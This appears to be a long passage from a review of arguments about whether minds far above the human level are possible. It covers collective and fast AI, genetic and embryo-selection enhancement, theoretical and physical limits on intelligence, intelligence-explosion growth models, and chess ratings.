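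In 1999, Kasparov played an online chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move and then chose it by vote, with advice from several strong young players. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played much better than its best members could have alone. Kasparov won after four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky suggests that the team would have made better use of its size if members could have copied one another's chess skill, or passed on a complete analysis instead of describing it in words. He also notes that Kasparov was reading the team's discussion, so the game is weaker evidence than it appears.

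Science may scale just as badly. Yudkowsky thinks the number of scientists has grown enormously while real progress has stayed roughly constant from decade to decade, though he admits this is an impression of fields he mostly knows from outside. The explanations he considers have opposite implications for machines. The problems may be getting harder as fast as the workforce grows, or discoveries may have to be made one after another. In either case, a million copies of a good scientist would run into the same difficulty. If the cause is instead that scientists train for years, communicate slowly, defend old theories until they retire and lose good ideas to bureaucracy, copies that share memories could avoid much of the waste.

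Speed would help more than numbers when each discovery depends on the one before it. Suppose a hundred discoveries must be made in order, and each takes a scientist a year. Ten thousand copies of an equally able machine, working at human speed, would still need a hundred years, while one copy running ten thousand times as fast would need less than four days if it had no experiments to wait for. A group with both speed and numbers might achieve far more than any human organisation. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would together amount to superintelligence.

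## Whether human brains could be enhanced beyond today's best

Premise 5 of the hardware-gap argument allows for altered brains as well as machines. I. J. Good suggested breeding people of greater genius if machines ever reached a limit. Several companies now offer parents a mild version of this by ranking their embryos on predicted intelligence.

### Many genes of small effect

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, and each one raises or lowers test scores by a tiny amount. Researchers compare relatives to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from differences in their genes. Hsu (2014) reports in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that IQs correlate at 0.77 for identical twins who grew up apart, 0.47 for full siblings who grew up together, and 0.05 for unrelated children in the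 same adoptive family.

Hsu concludes that genes probably account for more than half of the differences in intelligence among people who grew up in good conditions. The share can be much lower in studies that include children who had too little food or schooling, so heritability depends on the population and its circumstances.

The effects of the variants also roughly add up, so a variant that lowers scores by half a point lowers them by about that much whatever other variants a person has. Breeders predict the milk yield of dairy cattle well with models that just add effects. Adding effects works partly because many of the variants that matter are rare. If one person in ten carries each of two variants, only about one in a hundred carries both, so any interaction between the two contributes little to the differences between people.

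### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Hsu, a physicist, used this additive model to estimate how intelligent a person with all the favourable variants would be. Suppose 10,000 variants matter equally, and each person has an even chance of getting the better version of each. As with 10,000 coin tosses, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so a person with all 10,000 better versions would be 5,000 / 50 = 100 standard deviations above average. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is nominally an IQ of 1,600, though chance would essentially never produce such a person.

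The figure of 100 depends on the even odds. Hsu's data suggest that most of the variants are harmful and fairly rare. In his example, there are 10,000 harmful variants, each with a frequency of 10 per cent. The average person has 1,000 of them, and the standard deviation is about 30. Someone with none would be about 33 standard deviations above average, nominally an IQ of 600. If genes account for only half of the variation in scores, that person would be about 24 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 450.

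The number of variants is uncertain too. Hsu compared the genomes of several thousand people and found about 40 extra genetic differences for each standard deviation between two people's scores, but the random noise in the estimate was 50 to 100 differences. The ceiling grows only with the square root of the number of variants, so having a quarter as many variants would halve it. Half the ceiling would still be far above John von Neumann, whom Hsu places at perhaps 6 standard deviations above average.

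A bigger problem is that genetic effects that add up among living people may stop adding up far outside the human range. Hsu's method gave about as many variants for height as for intelligence. The standard deviation of men's height is about 7 centimetres, so a man 100 standard deviations above average would be almost 9 metres tall, and one 33 above would be about 4 metres tall. The tallest man on record reached 2.72 metres and needed leg braces to walk. A brain with every favourable variant might likewise run into limits of blood supply, heat or wiring that no living person comes near.

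Existing data might easily not show such a levelling-off. Suppose each standard deviation of genetic improvement adds 5 per cent less ability than the one before. The first three would add 2.85 standard deviations of ability instead of 3, a difference that would be very hard to detect, but the first hundred would add only about 20.

Even if the effects kept adding up, an IQ of 600 or 1,600 would have no settled meaning, since IQ only ranks people within a population. The scale is unreliable even for much smaller differences. In some cases, average scores rose by as much as 30 points over the twentieth century, which is called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Flynn concluded that people in 1900 had less practice at the abstract problems in the tests, not that they were intellectually disabled. He also held that the correlations behind g apply only to people in the same social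 setting. Hsu's hundred standard deviations are therefore a count of genetic variants, and nobody knows what a person with that count could do.

Hsu's better evidence comes from farming. After more than 100 generations of selection, the oil content of two strains of maize, one bred for high oil and one for low, differed by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild chicken ever reached. Breeding can clearly take a trait far beyond its natural range. But breeders did this over many generations and could discard the plants and animals that failed. Laying hens also often have fragile bones because their eggshells use so much calcium.

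On Hsu's estimate, ten standard deviations would be well beyond von Neumann. For minds smarter than any human so far to be possible, the effects would therefore have to keep adding up for only a few standard deviations beyond the smartest people who have lived, not for 100 or even 24.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the estimated effects of its genetic variants to give a polygenic score, and the parents can choose to have the embryo with the highest score implanted. They can only choose among the combinations of their genes that arose by chance, because the procedure doesn't edit DNA.

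The gain is the difference between the expected IQ of the top-scoring embryo and that of an average one. As The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, calculating it requires knowing how much embryos from the same parents vary and how accurately the score predicts differences within a family. In IQ points, the gain is approximately

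15 × z × √(r²/2),

where z is how many standard deviations the best of a batch lies above the batch's average, and r² is the share of variation in intelligence that the score predicts. The division by 2 is there because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that in the whole population. For a batch of five, z is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from screening embryos with the polygenic scores then available. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that figure is for about five viable embryos, and ten would give about 3 points.

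Scores have improved since then. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". As Freedom Bunker explains, this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who choose the highest-scoring embryo over an average one can expect to gain about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

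Nucleus says its score predicts about 19 per cent of the variation in ability between siblings, after correcting for errors in the test. Putting 19 per cent into the formula gives almost exactly the company's figures. The last column below shows what a perfect genetic score would give if genes account for half of the variation in intelligence.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain with a score that predicts 19 per cent | Gain with a perfect score |
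|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 5.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 7.1 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 11.6 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 15.0 points | 24.3 points |

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, and few couples get even ten from IVF. A perfect genetic score is also far off, because current scores mostly use common variants. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimates that choosing among ten embryos using common variants alone could gain at most 9 IQ points.

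The best evidence for these scores comes from comparing siblings. They share a home, so differences in family income or parenting cannot explain why one does better on a test than the other. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested another score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank. The score's effect was 88 per cent as large within families as among unrelated people, so most of its predictive power seems to come from people's own genes. The researchers kept the exact method secret because it belongs to a commercial product. In a separate group of American children, the score's effect was about two-thirds as large among African Americans as among those of European ancestry.

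Embryo selection can produce an average gain without identifying which embryo will become the cleverest child. Karavani and colleagues found that in large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. A child selected using Nucleus's score could easily have an IQ 20 points above or below the prediction. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

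The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that the technology is unproven and that clinics should not yet use it. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. Some clinics offer it anyway. In the CBS News story *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, one woman said she had paid about $10,000 for Nucleus to screen her embryos, though her main aim was a healthy baby.

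### Raising the average and exceeding the best

A gain of 7 points would raise a child's expected IQ from 100 to 107, far below that of the smartest humans. *How to have Polygenically Screened Children*, a guide that favours such screening, puts the gain at 3 to 8 points but warns parents not to expect a "baby Einstein" unless the parents themselves are already Nobel laureates.

If a whole population gained 7 IQ points, though, exceptionally intelligent people would become much more common. If scores followed an exact bell curve, the share of people above 145 would be about four times as large, and the share above 190, von Neumann's supposed level, about 16 times as large. Few people, if any, would be far above von Neumann's level.

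The gains could also build up if each generation selected embryos again. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and thought larger effects were possible over several generations.

Laboratories might eventually compress those generations into months. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay by an advocate, describes several ways to do this. One is to edit many genetic variants in a stem cell. Another is to put cells through repeated rounds of the kind of division that makes eggs and sperm, which shuffles the genes, and keep the best-scoring cells each time. The advocate's goal is to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average.

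It estimates that these methods could raise a polygenic score by 10 standard deviations. The score it uses has a correlation of about one-third with IQ, so the expected gain in intelligence is 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That would put the child of average parents at about 150, still below the best humans. Raising intelligence by seven standard deviations would require raising that score by about 21 standard deviations, or by about 16 if the score were as accurate as Nucleus claims its own is. Nobody knows whether the genetic effects would still be additive at such extreme scores.

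The method also requires laboratory-made cells to have the right chemical marks on their DNA. These marks control when genes are active, and an embryo can't develop healthily without the right ones. According to the essay, nobody yet fully understands how to add them. This may only delay the method, since ordinary eggs and sperm acquire the marks naturally.

### Why evolution has not already done it

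If a simple change could make people smarter without any drawback, natural selection should already have made it. This objection has been called "Algernon's law", a name that recalls *Flowers for Algernon*, a story about a man whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) turns the objection into a test for any proposed enhancement. Anyone who proposes one should have a good explanation for why humans have not already evolved it, and should suspect a hidden drawback if they don't. Genetically engineered "Doogie" mice, for example, had better memories but were also more sensitive to pain.

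Bostrom and colleagues describe three kinds of good explanation, one of which is that conditions have changed. The brain uses about 60 per cent of a newborn's energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but matters little where food is plentiful. Large heads made birth dangerous before caesareans. A longer childhood would give the brain more time to grow, but it used to mean more years in which a child might die. A change that made the brain grow slightly more before birth, or for slightly longer afterwards, might therefore have been harmful in the past but useful now.

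The demands on brains have changed as well. Someone who kept looking up to check for predators may have lived longer than someone who could concentrate on one thing for hours, but an office worker needs to concentrate. Evolution has had little time to favour people who are good at reading or formal mathematics. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve these skills, though perhaps smell or navigation would get worse.

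A second explanation is that evolution could not make the change, or has not had time to. No animal could evolve a silicon chip. Evolution can also get stuck when every small step makes things worse, even if a large step would help. The appendix may be an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so natural selection cannot remove it gradually. Some useful mutations may not yet have had time to spread. One that raises the number of offspring by only 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to go from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies.

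The third explanation is that natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, which is different from what people want. Better mathematicians, for example, may not have more children. People might reasonably accept an enhancement that somewhat reduced their fertility.

The most direct answer to the objection, as it applies to Hsu's estimate, is that people carry harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. In his example, each harmful variant lowers IQ by about half a point. A loss that small hardly affects how many children someone has, so selection removes the variant very slowly. Removing hundreds of these variants at once would be a much stronger intervention than selection among natural births, and it would not require a better brain design than the one evolution found. However, some of the variants may have benefits that no one has noticed, so removing them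 all could also do harm.

These answers make it plausible that human intelligence could increase, but most of them do not show by how much. Caesareans and cheap food would permit larger brains, for instance, but brain size is only weakly related to intelligence among living people. At the rate found in the UK Biobank scans, doubling brain size would add only about 50 IQ points.

### Drugs, implants and education

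The evolutionary objection is strongest against drugs, because the body makes many substances that act on the brain and could presumably have evolved to make more of them. Stimulants such as methylphenidate help people concentrate but make their thinking less relaxed and wandering. In healthy adults, a single dose typically improves scores on mental tests by about a fifth of a standard deviation (3 points on an IQ scale) or less. Bostrom and colleagues are wary of drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep has functions that scientists don't fully understand.

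Education has larger measured effects. An extra year of school raises IQ by roughly one to five points. American adults in 1900 averaged about seven years of schooling, and Hsu thinks the increase since then explains part of the Flynn effect. But the best scientists already have a lot of education, so more of it is unlikely to produce minds far beyond theirs.

Implants could in principle do more by giving the brain parts that it could never evolve. So far they have mainly helped people with paralysis or other disabilities regain lost abilities. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* says that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and guesses that a major improvement in problem-solving would need more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

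The more fundamental problem, according to the essay, is that nobody knows how to write a program whose results would be useful to a brain in the middle of a thought. A faster link to a computer would not solve this, because a phone screen already supplies far more information than people can act on. The essay's preferred approach is therefore to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, either within one person or between two, in the hope that neurons would learn to use the extra connections. It describes this as worth trying but of uncertain help with difficult problems.

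Gene editing has similar limits in adults. The essay's optimistic ceiling is two or three standard deviations, because many of the relevant genes act only during childhood and the edits would not reach every cell.

### The biological core

Chalmers expects that any enhancement that keeps a biological core will eventually fall behind machines. Neurons are slow, and the brain's architecture may limit the kinds of thoughts it can have as well as their speed. He suspects that brain enhancement would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. After that, people would either replace all the biological parts or design new systems from scratch.

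The line between human enhancement and artificial intelligence is partly a matter of definition. Chalmers counts people with computing implants as artificial if the implants are part of how they think, and he sets the human baseline at today's standards. If an implant did most of a person's thinking, that person would be better evidence of what machines can do than of what brains can.

Chalmers doesn't estimate where the biological limits lie, and his argument doesn't imply that today's best brains have reached them. A person ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would still have slow neurons, but von Neumann's neurons were slow too, so slowness alone doesn't rule out such a person.

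## Whether there are limits close above the human level

The size of the birth canal and the supply of food may explain why human brains stopped growing, but they don't limit machines. Premise 4 of the hardware-gap argument fails only if some limit applies to every possible kind of mind and lies at or just above the level of the best humans.

Writers often discuss three different limits together. A limit on intelligence caps how well any mind can think. A limit on achievement caps what even the best thinker can do; it might be unable to forecast the weather a year ahead, for example. A limit on growth caps how quickly minds can improve. Only a limit on intelligence could directly refute premise 4. A mind far better than any human's would still be a superintelligence even if engineers needed two centuries to build it and it could not forecast next year's weather.

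### The extension argument

Chalmers argues that people who could build a machine as intelligent as an average human could soon build one more intelligent than any human. His reason is that they will probably build the first machine by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

Chalmers holds that only the claim about extendible methods needs defending, because the rest follows from the definition. But a method that could turn an average machine into a slightly above-average one would also be extendible, so the argument also needs improvements large enough to cover the whole distance from an average person to the smartest. Writers disagree about how large that distance is.

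In defence of the claim, Chalmers points out that people have been able to improve almost every program ever written. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may be an exception, but he expects that emulated brains, running fast or in large groups, would greatly help the search for an extendible method.

He sees two ways the argument could fail. Humans may already be at a maximum, either because no mind can be more intelligent or because no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones. Or better minds may be possible, but humans may be able to create minds only up to exactly the human level. The second would be an odd coincidence, and it would show only that humans can't build smarter minds, not that such minds are impossible. Evolution produced human minds without any intelligence of its own, so a process can create something more intelligent than itself.

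Chalmers thinks humans are unlikely to be stuck on a local peak, where every small change to a mind makes it worse, because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways. The more kinds of change there are, the more likely it is that at least one helps. Designers can also skip intermediate designs and build a promising one that differs substantially from existing minds. The argument about small changes is weaker for brains than for designs picked at random, since evolution has been trying small changes for a very long time and keeping the ones that help. But evolution keeps changes that increase the number of descendants, so a small change could still make brains more intelligent even if none would increase reproductive success.

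In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) disputes the assumption that better learning algorithms would follow soon. Learning algorithms often stop improving at a task, whatever their developers try. Walsh attributes deep learning's successes mostly to larger networks and more data, and notes that a system's skill at recognising speech had done nothing to improve deep learning itself.

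Progress since then has weakened this objection. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about threefold a year over the past decade, or nearly 60,000-fold in total. AI systems have begun to contribute, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing. Using less computing for the same task doesn't in itself make a system more capable, but it lets developers train a more capable one on the same budget. In any case, Walsh doubts only the speed of improvement. He predicted in 2016 that machines would exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, even if people had to program much of it "painfully ourselves".

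### The best possible agent

Intelligence has a limit in one formal sense. The Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, has a maximum, and the theoretical agent AIXI reaches it.

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the probability of the rest. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future. It will pull an unfamiliar lever if what it might learn is expected to gain it more reward than the pull is likely to lose, and it stops experimenting once it is sure enough of how things work.

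Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can carry out its calculation. Genewein and colleagues explain that programs can approximate it, and do so better with more computing power. But the simplest approximations would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to keep improving steadily. The theory also implies a limit on how much any mind can learn from little data. On average over all computable environments, no way of predicting makes a smaller total error than AIXI's.

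Hutter, who devised AIXI, notes that an upper limit on intelligence seems to rule out an intelligence explosion, since intelligence could not grow without end. His example is a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe. The game has a perfect strategy, and any child who has learned it can draw against the most intelligent possible player, so the limit in that world is at the human level. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody has come close to computing it, and the real world is far more complex than chess.

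A ceiling therefore exists, but that doesn't show how far below it humans are. Hutter considers the possibility that people already achieve their goals almost as well as any mind could. Behaviour that looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible once someone identified the right goal. He doubts that humans are near the maximum but says he cannot rule it out. He also sees no good argument that humans are near even the biological limit.

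Whether a ceiling counts as near also depends on the scale. If the best humans get 99 per cent of the tasks in some field right, the ceiling on that scale is only one point above them. But they make a mistake about once in every 100 tasks, while a mind that gets 99.99 per cent right makes one in every 10,000, and the number of tasks per mistake can rise without limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) gives a similar example, an engineer's measure of time between failures, which goes to infinity as the percentage of correct answers reaches 100.

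Hutter finds the scale with a maximum more natural for games, because a program that plays very slightly better is only very slightly more intelligent. The number of tasks completed between mistakes is more informative for a long proof or a computer chip, which one error can ruin.

The Legg-Hutter score could also make a large difference in ability look small. Most of its weight falls on very simple environments, where people may already do well. Humans could then get most of the maximum score, with only a small remainder left for environments complicated enough to contain physics or engineering. Hutter allows that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might determine who survives or holds power.

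### Physics, computation and prediction

Genewein and colleagues list several fundamental limits on any superintelligence. One physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If the brain does 10^15 operations per second, as many estimates suggest, that is seven million erasures for each operation, far more than a multiplication needs. The brain would be close to the limit for its power supply only if it did about 10^21 operations per second, which would require single neurons to be as powerful as a minority of researchers have suspected. Even then, a machine could use more power than the brain does.

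Other physical limits are even further away. Bremermann's limit allows a kilogram of matter to process about 10^50 bits per second. The Bekenstein bound allows an object with the size and mass of a brain to hold about 10^42 bits, while the upper estimate for human memory, 60 terabytes, is about 5 × 10^14 bits. No one knows how to build anything close to these limits, so they are little help in judging which machines are feasible, but they don't restrict minds to near the human level.

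The rest of the list mainly limits what a mind can achieve. For some problems, each added item doubles the work. A machine a million times as fast as another can then handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because doubling 20 times gives roughly a million. Walsh adds that for some problems even a good approximate answer is too hard to compute. Genewein and colleagues point out that such results often concern the worst case, and that programs often find good solutions in practice with far less work. Logic also sets limits, since no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

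Prediction has limits too, because measurements are never exact. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, however clever the forecaster. Some knowledge also has to come from experiments. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, however intelligent he was, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, and the measurements of light that later physicists had.

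Limits like these could still matter to the claim indirectly, because a superintelligence must greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all domains. If humans were already close to the best possible result in most domains, as they are in tic-tac-toe, no mind could qualify. Some tasks are like that, such as predicting eclipses, which future astronomers won't do much better than today's. But in fields such as medicine and engineering, people keep finding better solutions, so the best results so far are not the best possible. Genewein and colleagues note that the fundamental limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a full human brain.

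### Diminishing returns

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious reason to doubt this thesis. A first gain of 10 per cent might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

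Gains that halve in this way soon add little. After three generations, intelligence is 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 = 1.18 times the original, and it never exceeds about 1.21 times. With a constant gain of 10 per cent per generation, it passes that level in the third generation and keeps growing. The outcome depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink, as the table shows for a first gain of 10 per cent.

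| Each gain compared with the one before | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |
| 90 per cent as large | 1.88 times | 2.65 times | 2.65 times |
| 99 per cent as large | 2.49 times | 460 times | about 17,000 times |
| The same | 2.59 times | about 13,800 times | none |

Someone who saw only the first ten generations could hardly tell the last two rows apart. Intelligence can also rise without limit even though the gains keep shrinking. This happens if the gain is 10 per cent in the first generation, a half of 10 per cent in the second, a third of 10 per cent in the third and so on, though intelligence then takes more than 600 generations to double.

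The AI researcher Drew McDermott used the first kind of series against Chalmers, arguing that exponentially shrinking increases must reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a fixed minimum gain in each generation. That assumption makes the argument valid but doesn't show that real gains stay above any minimum. McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that a small extension is enough to pass the human level, and that more intelligent systems would probably find new methods when the old ones could be extended no further.

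Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by saying that small differences in ability among people lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped create the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. But no computer that Turing designed was more intelligent than he was. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports a related complaint, that Chalmers conflates the ability to design with intelligence.

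A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument, in which a "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests that the limited capacity of human brains would bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good can reply that machine designers can increase the capacity itself. Still, the parody shows that being better at an activity that includes training one's successors does not guarantee that each generation will surpass the last.

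### Whether growth can continue

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects mainly to the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. Rapid growth often levels off. For example, a famous 1960 model, fitted to past growth, predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations expects it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

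Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as fish in a pond become harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but research on chips became 18 times less productive, so companies had to spend far more on it to keep up that pace.

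The same example shows that diminishing returns are weak evidence about how close a limit is. At one doubling every two years, the number of components on a chip grew by a factor of about three million over those 43 years. Someone who noticed in the 1970s that progress was getting harder and concluded that chips were near their limit would have been badly wrong.

However, more components do not mean proportionately more intelligence. Doubling every two years for 50 years multiplies the number of components by about 33 million, and Thorstad asks in what sense machines could have become 33 million times as intelligent. According to another *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad thinks each improvement in hardware has brought a smaller gain in intelligence than the last. That would make very large gains difficult, but not impossible. Thorstad is willing to assume that machines may approach human intelligence,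 and says these doubts do not imply that the intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to recent sceptics, arguing on philosophical and empirical grounds that people should take the singularity hypothesis more seriously. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position. According to the paper, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that AI systems could improve themselves enough in a short time to matter for safety.

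Harder ideas need not slow progress down if AI systems do the research, because each improvement also increases the amount of research they can do. Ord describes a model of this from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI researchers and C the computing power they run on. Then A grows at the rate

δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β),

where δ is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help when some of them duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If C stays fixed, progress speeds up when λ is greater than β and slows down when it is smaller. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 19 per cent less time than the last. With β at 1.2, each takes about 32 per cent more.

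Even in the slow case, efficiency in this model never stops growing. Ord calls that a by-product of the simple formula, and points out that A measures how efficiently AI can do research, not how intelligent it is. But the model does show that growth can be slow without having a ceiling.

Ord also considers limits on the rate of growth. A round of improvement can take anywhere from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips. If no round can take less than some minimum time, and each brings the same percentage gain, growth can be exponential but no faster. Machines would still get as far above the human level as any ceiling on intelligence allowed.

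Past growth is a poor guide to where such a ceiling lies. In the S-shaped curve that Ord uses as an example, a quantity A with a ceiling K has a percentage growth rate proportional to 1 − A/K. When A is a hundredth of K, it still grows at 99 per cent of the rate it would have without a ceiling. The slowdown becomes obvious only when the ceiling is near, and a temporary obstacle can cause a slowdown that looks the same.

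### A simulation in which more intelligence soon stops helping

Luuk built a simulation in which agents search for useful discoveries among hypotheses, most of which are worthless in the harder versions. An agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. At each step the agent has a probability β of choosing the best hypothesis available, and otherwise chooses at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of choosing a productive one is therefore

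β + (1 − β) × r.

Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is. An agent with β = 0.9, which Luuk calls superintelligent, finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as a "regular" agent with β = 0.1. The advantage was smallest when there were no worthless hypotheses to avoid. An agent with a perfect β of 1.0 was only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as one with β = 0.9.

This levelling-off follows largely from how Luuk defines intelligence. The scale ends at 1 because no agent can do better than choosing the best hypothesis every time. Intelligence in the model affects only which hypothesis an agent tests, so a cleverer agent cannot think of a hypothesis outside the model, design one experiment to settle ten questions, or work out an answer without a test. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the way scientists combine earlier results.

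The simulation also doesn't show that the limit is near the human level, because it doesn't establish where people are on the scale from 0 to 1. If people resemble the "regular" agent, a perfect agent could be up to ten times as fast. They would have almost nothing to gain if they resembled the agent at 0.9, but Luuk reserves that level for superintelligence.

### Whether any argument puts the ceiling near humans

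The logician Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that AI can never become superintelligent. He claimed that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful class, one able to solve problems that no Turing machine can. Chalmers replied that the class of ordinary computers includes an enormous range of intelligence. If human minds belong to that class, so do those of mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top.

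Walsh suggests that limits may emerge from the complexity of intelligence itself, and compares them to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think humans are close to such a limit, but equally little reason to think it is far above them. Dunbar's number is an awkward example, though, because it comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. If the correlation is causal, a larger brain would raise the limit.

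A shortage of training data is a more plausible reason for machines in particular to stall near the human level. Today's language models learn mostly from what people have written, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Ord adds that existing data lack much of the knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. A system that only imitated experts might end up about as good as they are. But this would limit only one way of training machines. Systems can also learn from experiments, simulations and their own attempts at problems, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess without any human games.

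Ord lists similar limits on particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best way to use the same computing power. Progress could stop at any of these limits for a long time, perhaps for good if nobody found a way around it, but that would not show that better minds are impossible.

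Another general reason to doubt a ceiling near the human level is that humans are probably not far above the minimum intelligence civilisation requires, since they developed it soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to. McDermott, though sceptical of superintelligence, agreed that it would be surprising if this minimum were also the maximum possible. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument, but thinks it would be surprising if the two were even close, given the vast range of possible computations and how little of it evolution can have explored. Someone who believes that human minds can understand anything understandable could reply that the two levels are close because the ability that made civilisation possible is also the last one there is to gain. The argument is therefore weaker for anyone who finds that belief plausible.

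Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as single ones. Chalmers likewise holds that speed and numbers could take machines far beyond people even if no algorithm were much better than the brain's. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of brilliant people on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would have to think roughly 158 million times as fast as a human, far more than the factor of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares defend.

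## Where machines already outperform the best humans

Machines already outperform the best humans at some tasks that take thought, so the human level is not a ceiling on every ability. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, programs overtook the best Go players about twenty years later, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. These cases also give some idea of how far ability can exceed the human level, at least where we can measure it.

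### Chess

Chess players are ranked by Elo ratings, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player is d points below another, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player who is 100 points behind can expect 36 per cent of the points, and one who is 400 behind can expect 9 per cent. A gap of 700 leaves the weaker side with about 1.7 per cent, which in 100 games might mean three or four draws and no wins.

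Vinding uses chess ratings to argue that the best humans are already close to perfect play. A beginner starts at around 300, and Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 is the highest rating any person has reached. Estimates put the best possible player at around 3,600. At his peak, Carlsen was almost 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below perfect play. If the difference between Einstein and the average person were small compared with the room for improvement above them, one would expect the gap above Carlsen to be larger than the gap below him.

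Chess engines' ratings have since reached the supposed ceiling. The strongest engines are rated above 3,600 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers compile from games between programs. That doesn't show that they play perfectly, because engines mostly play each other and their ratings are only loosely comparable with human ones.

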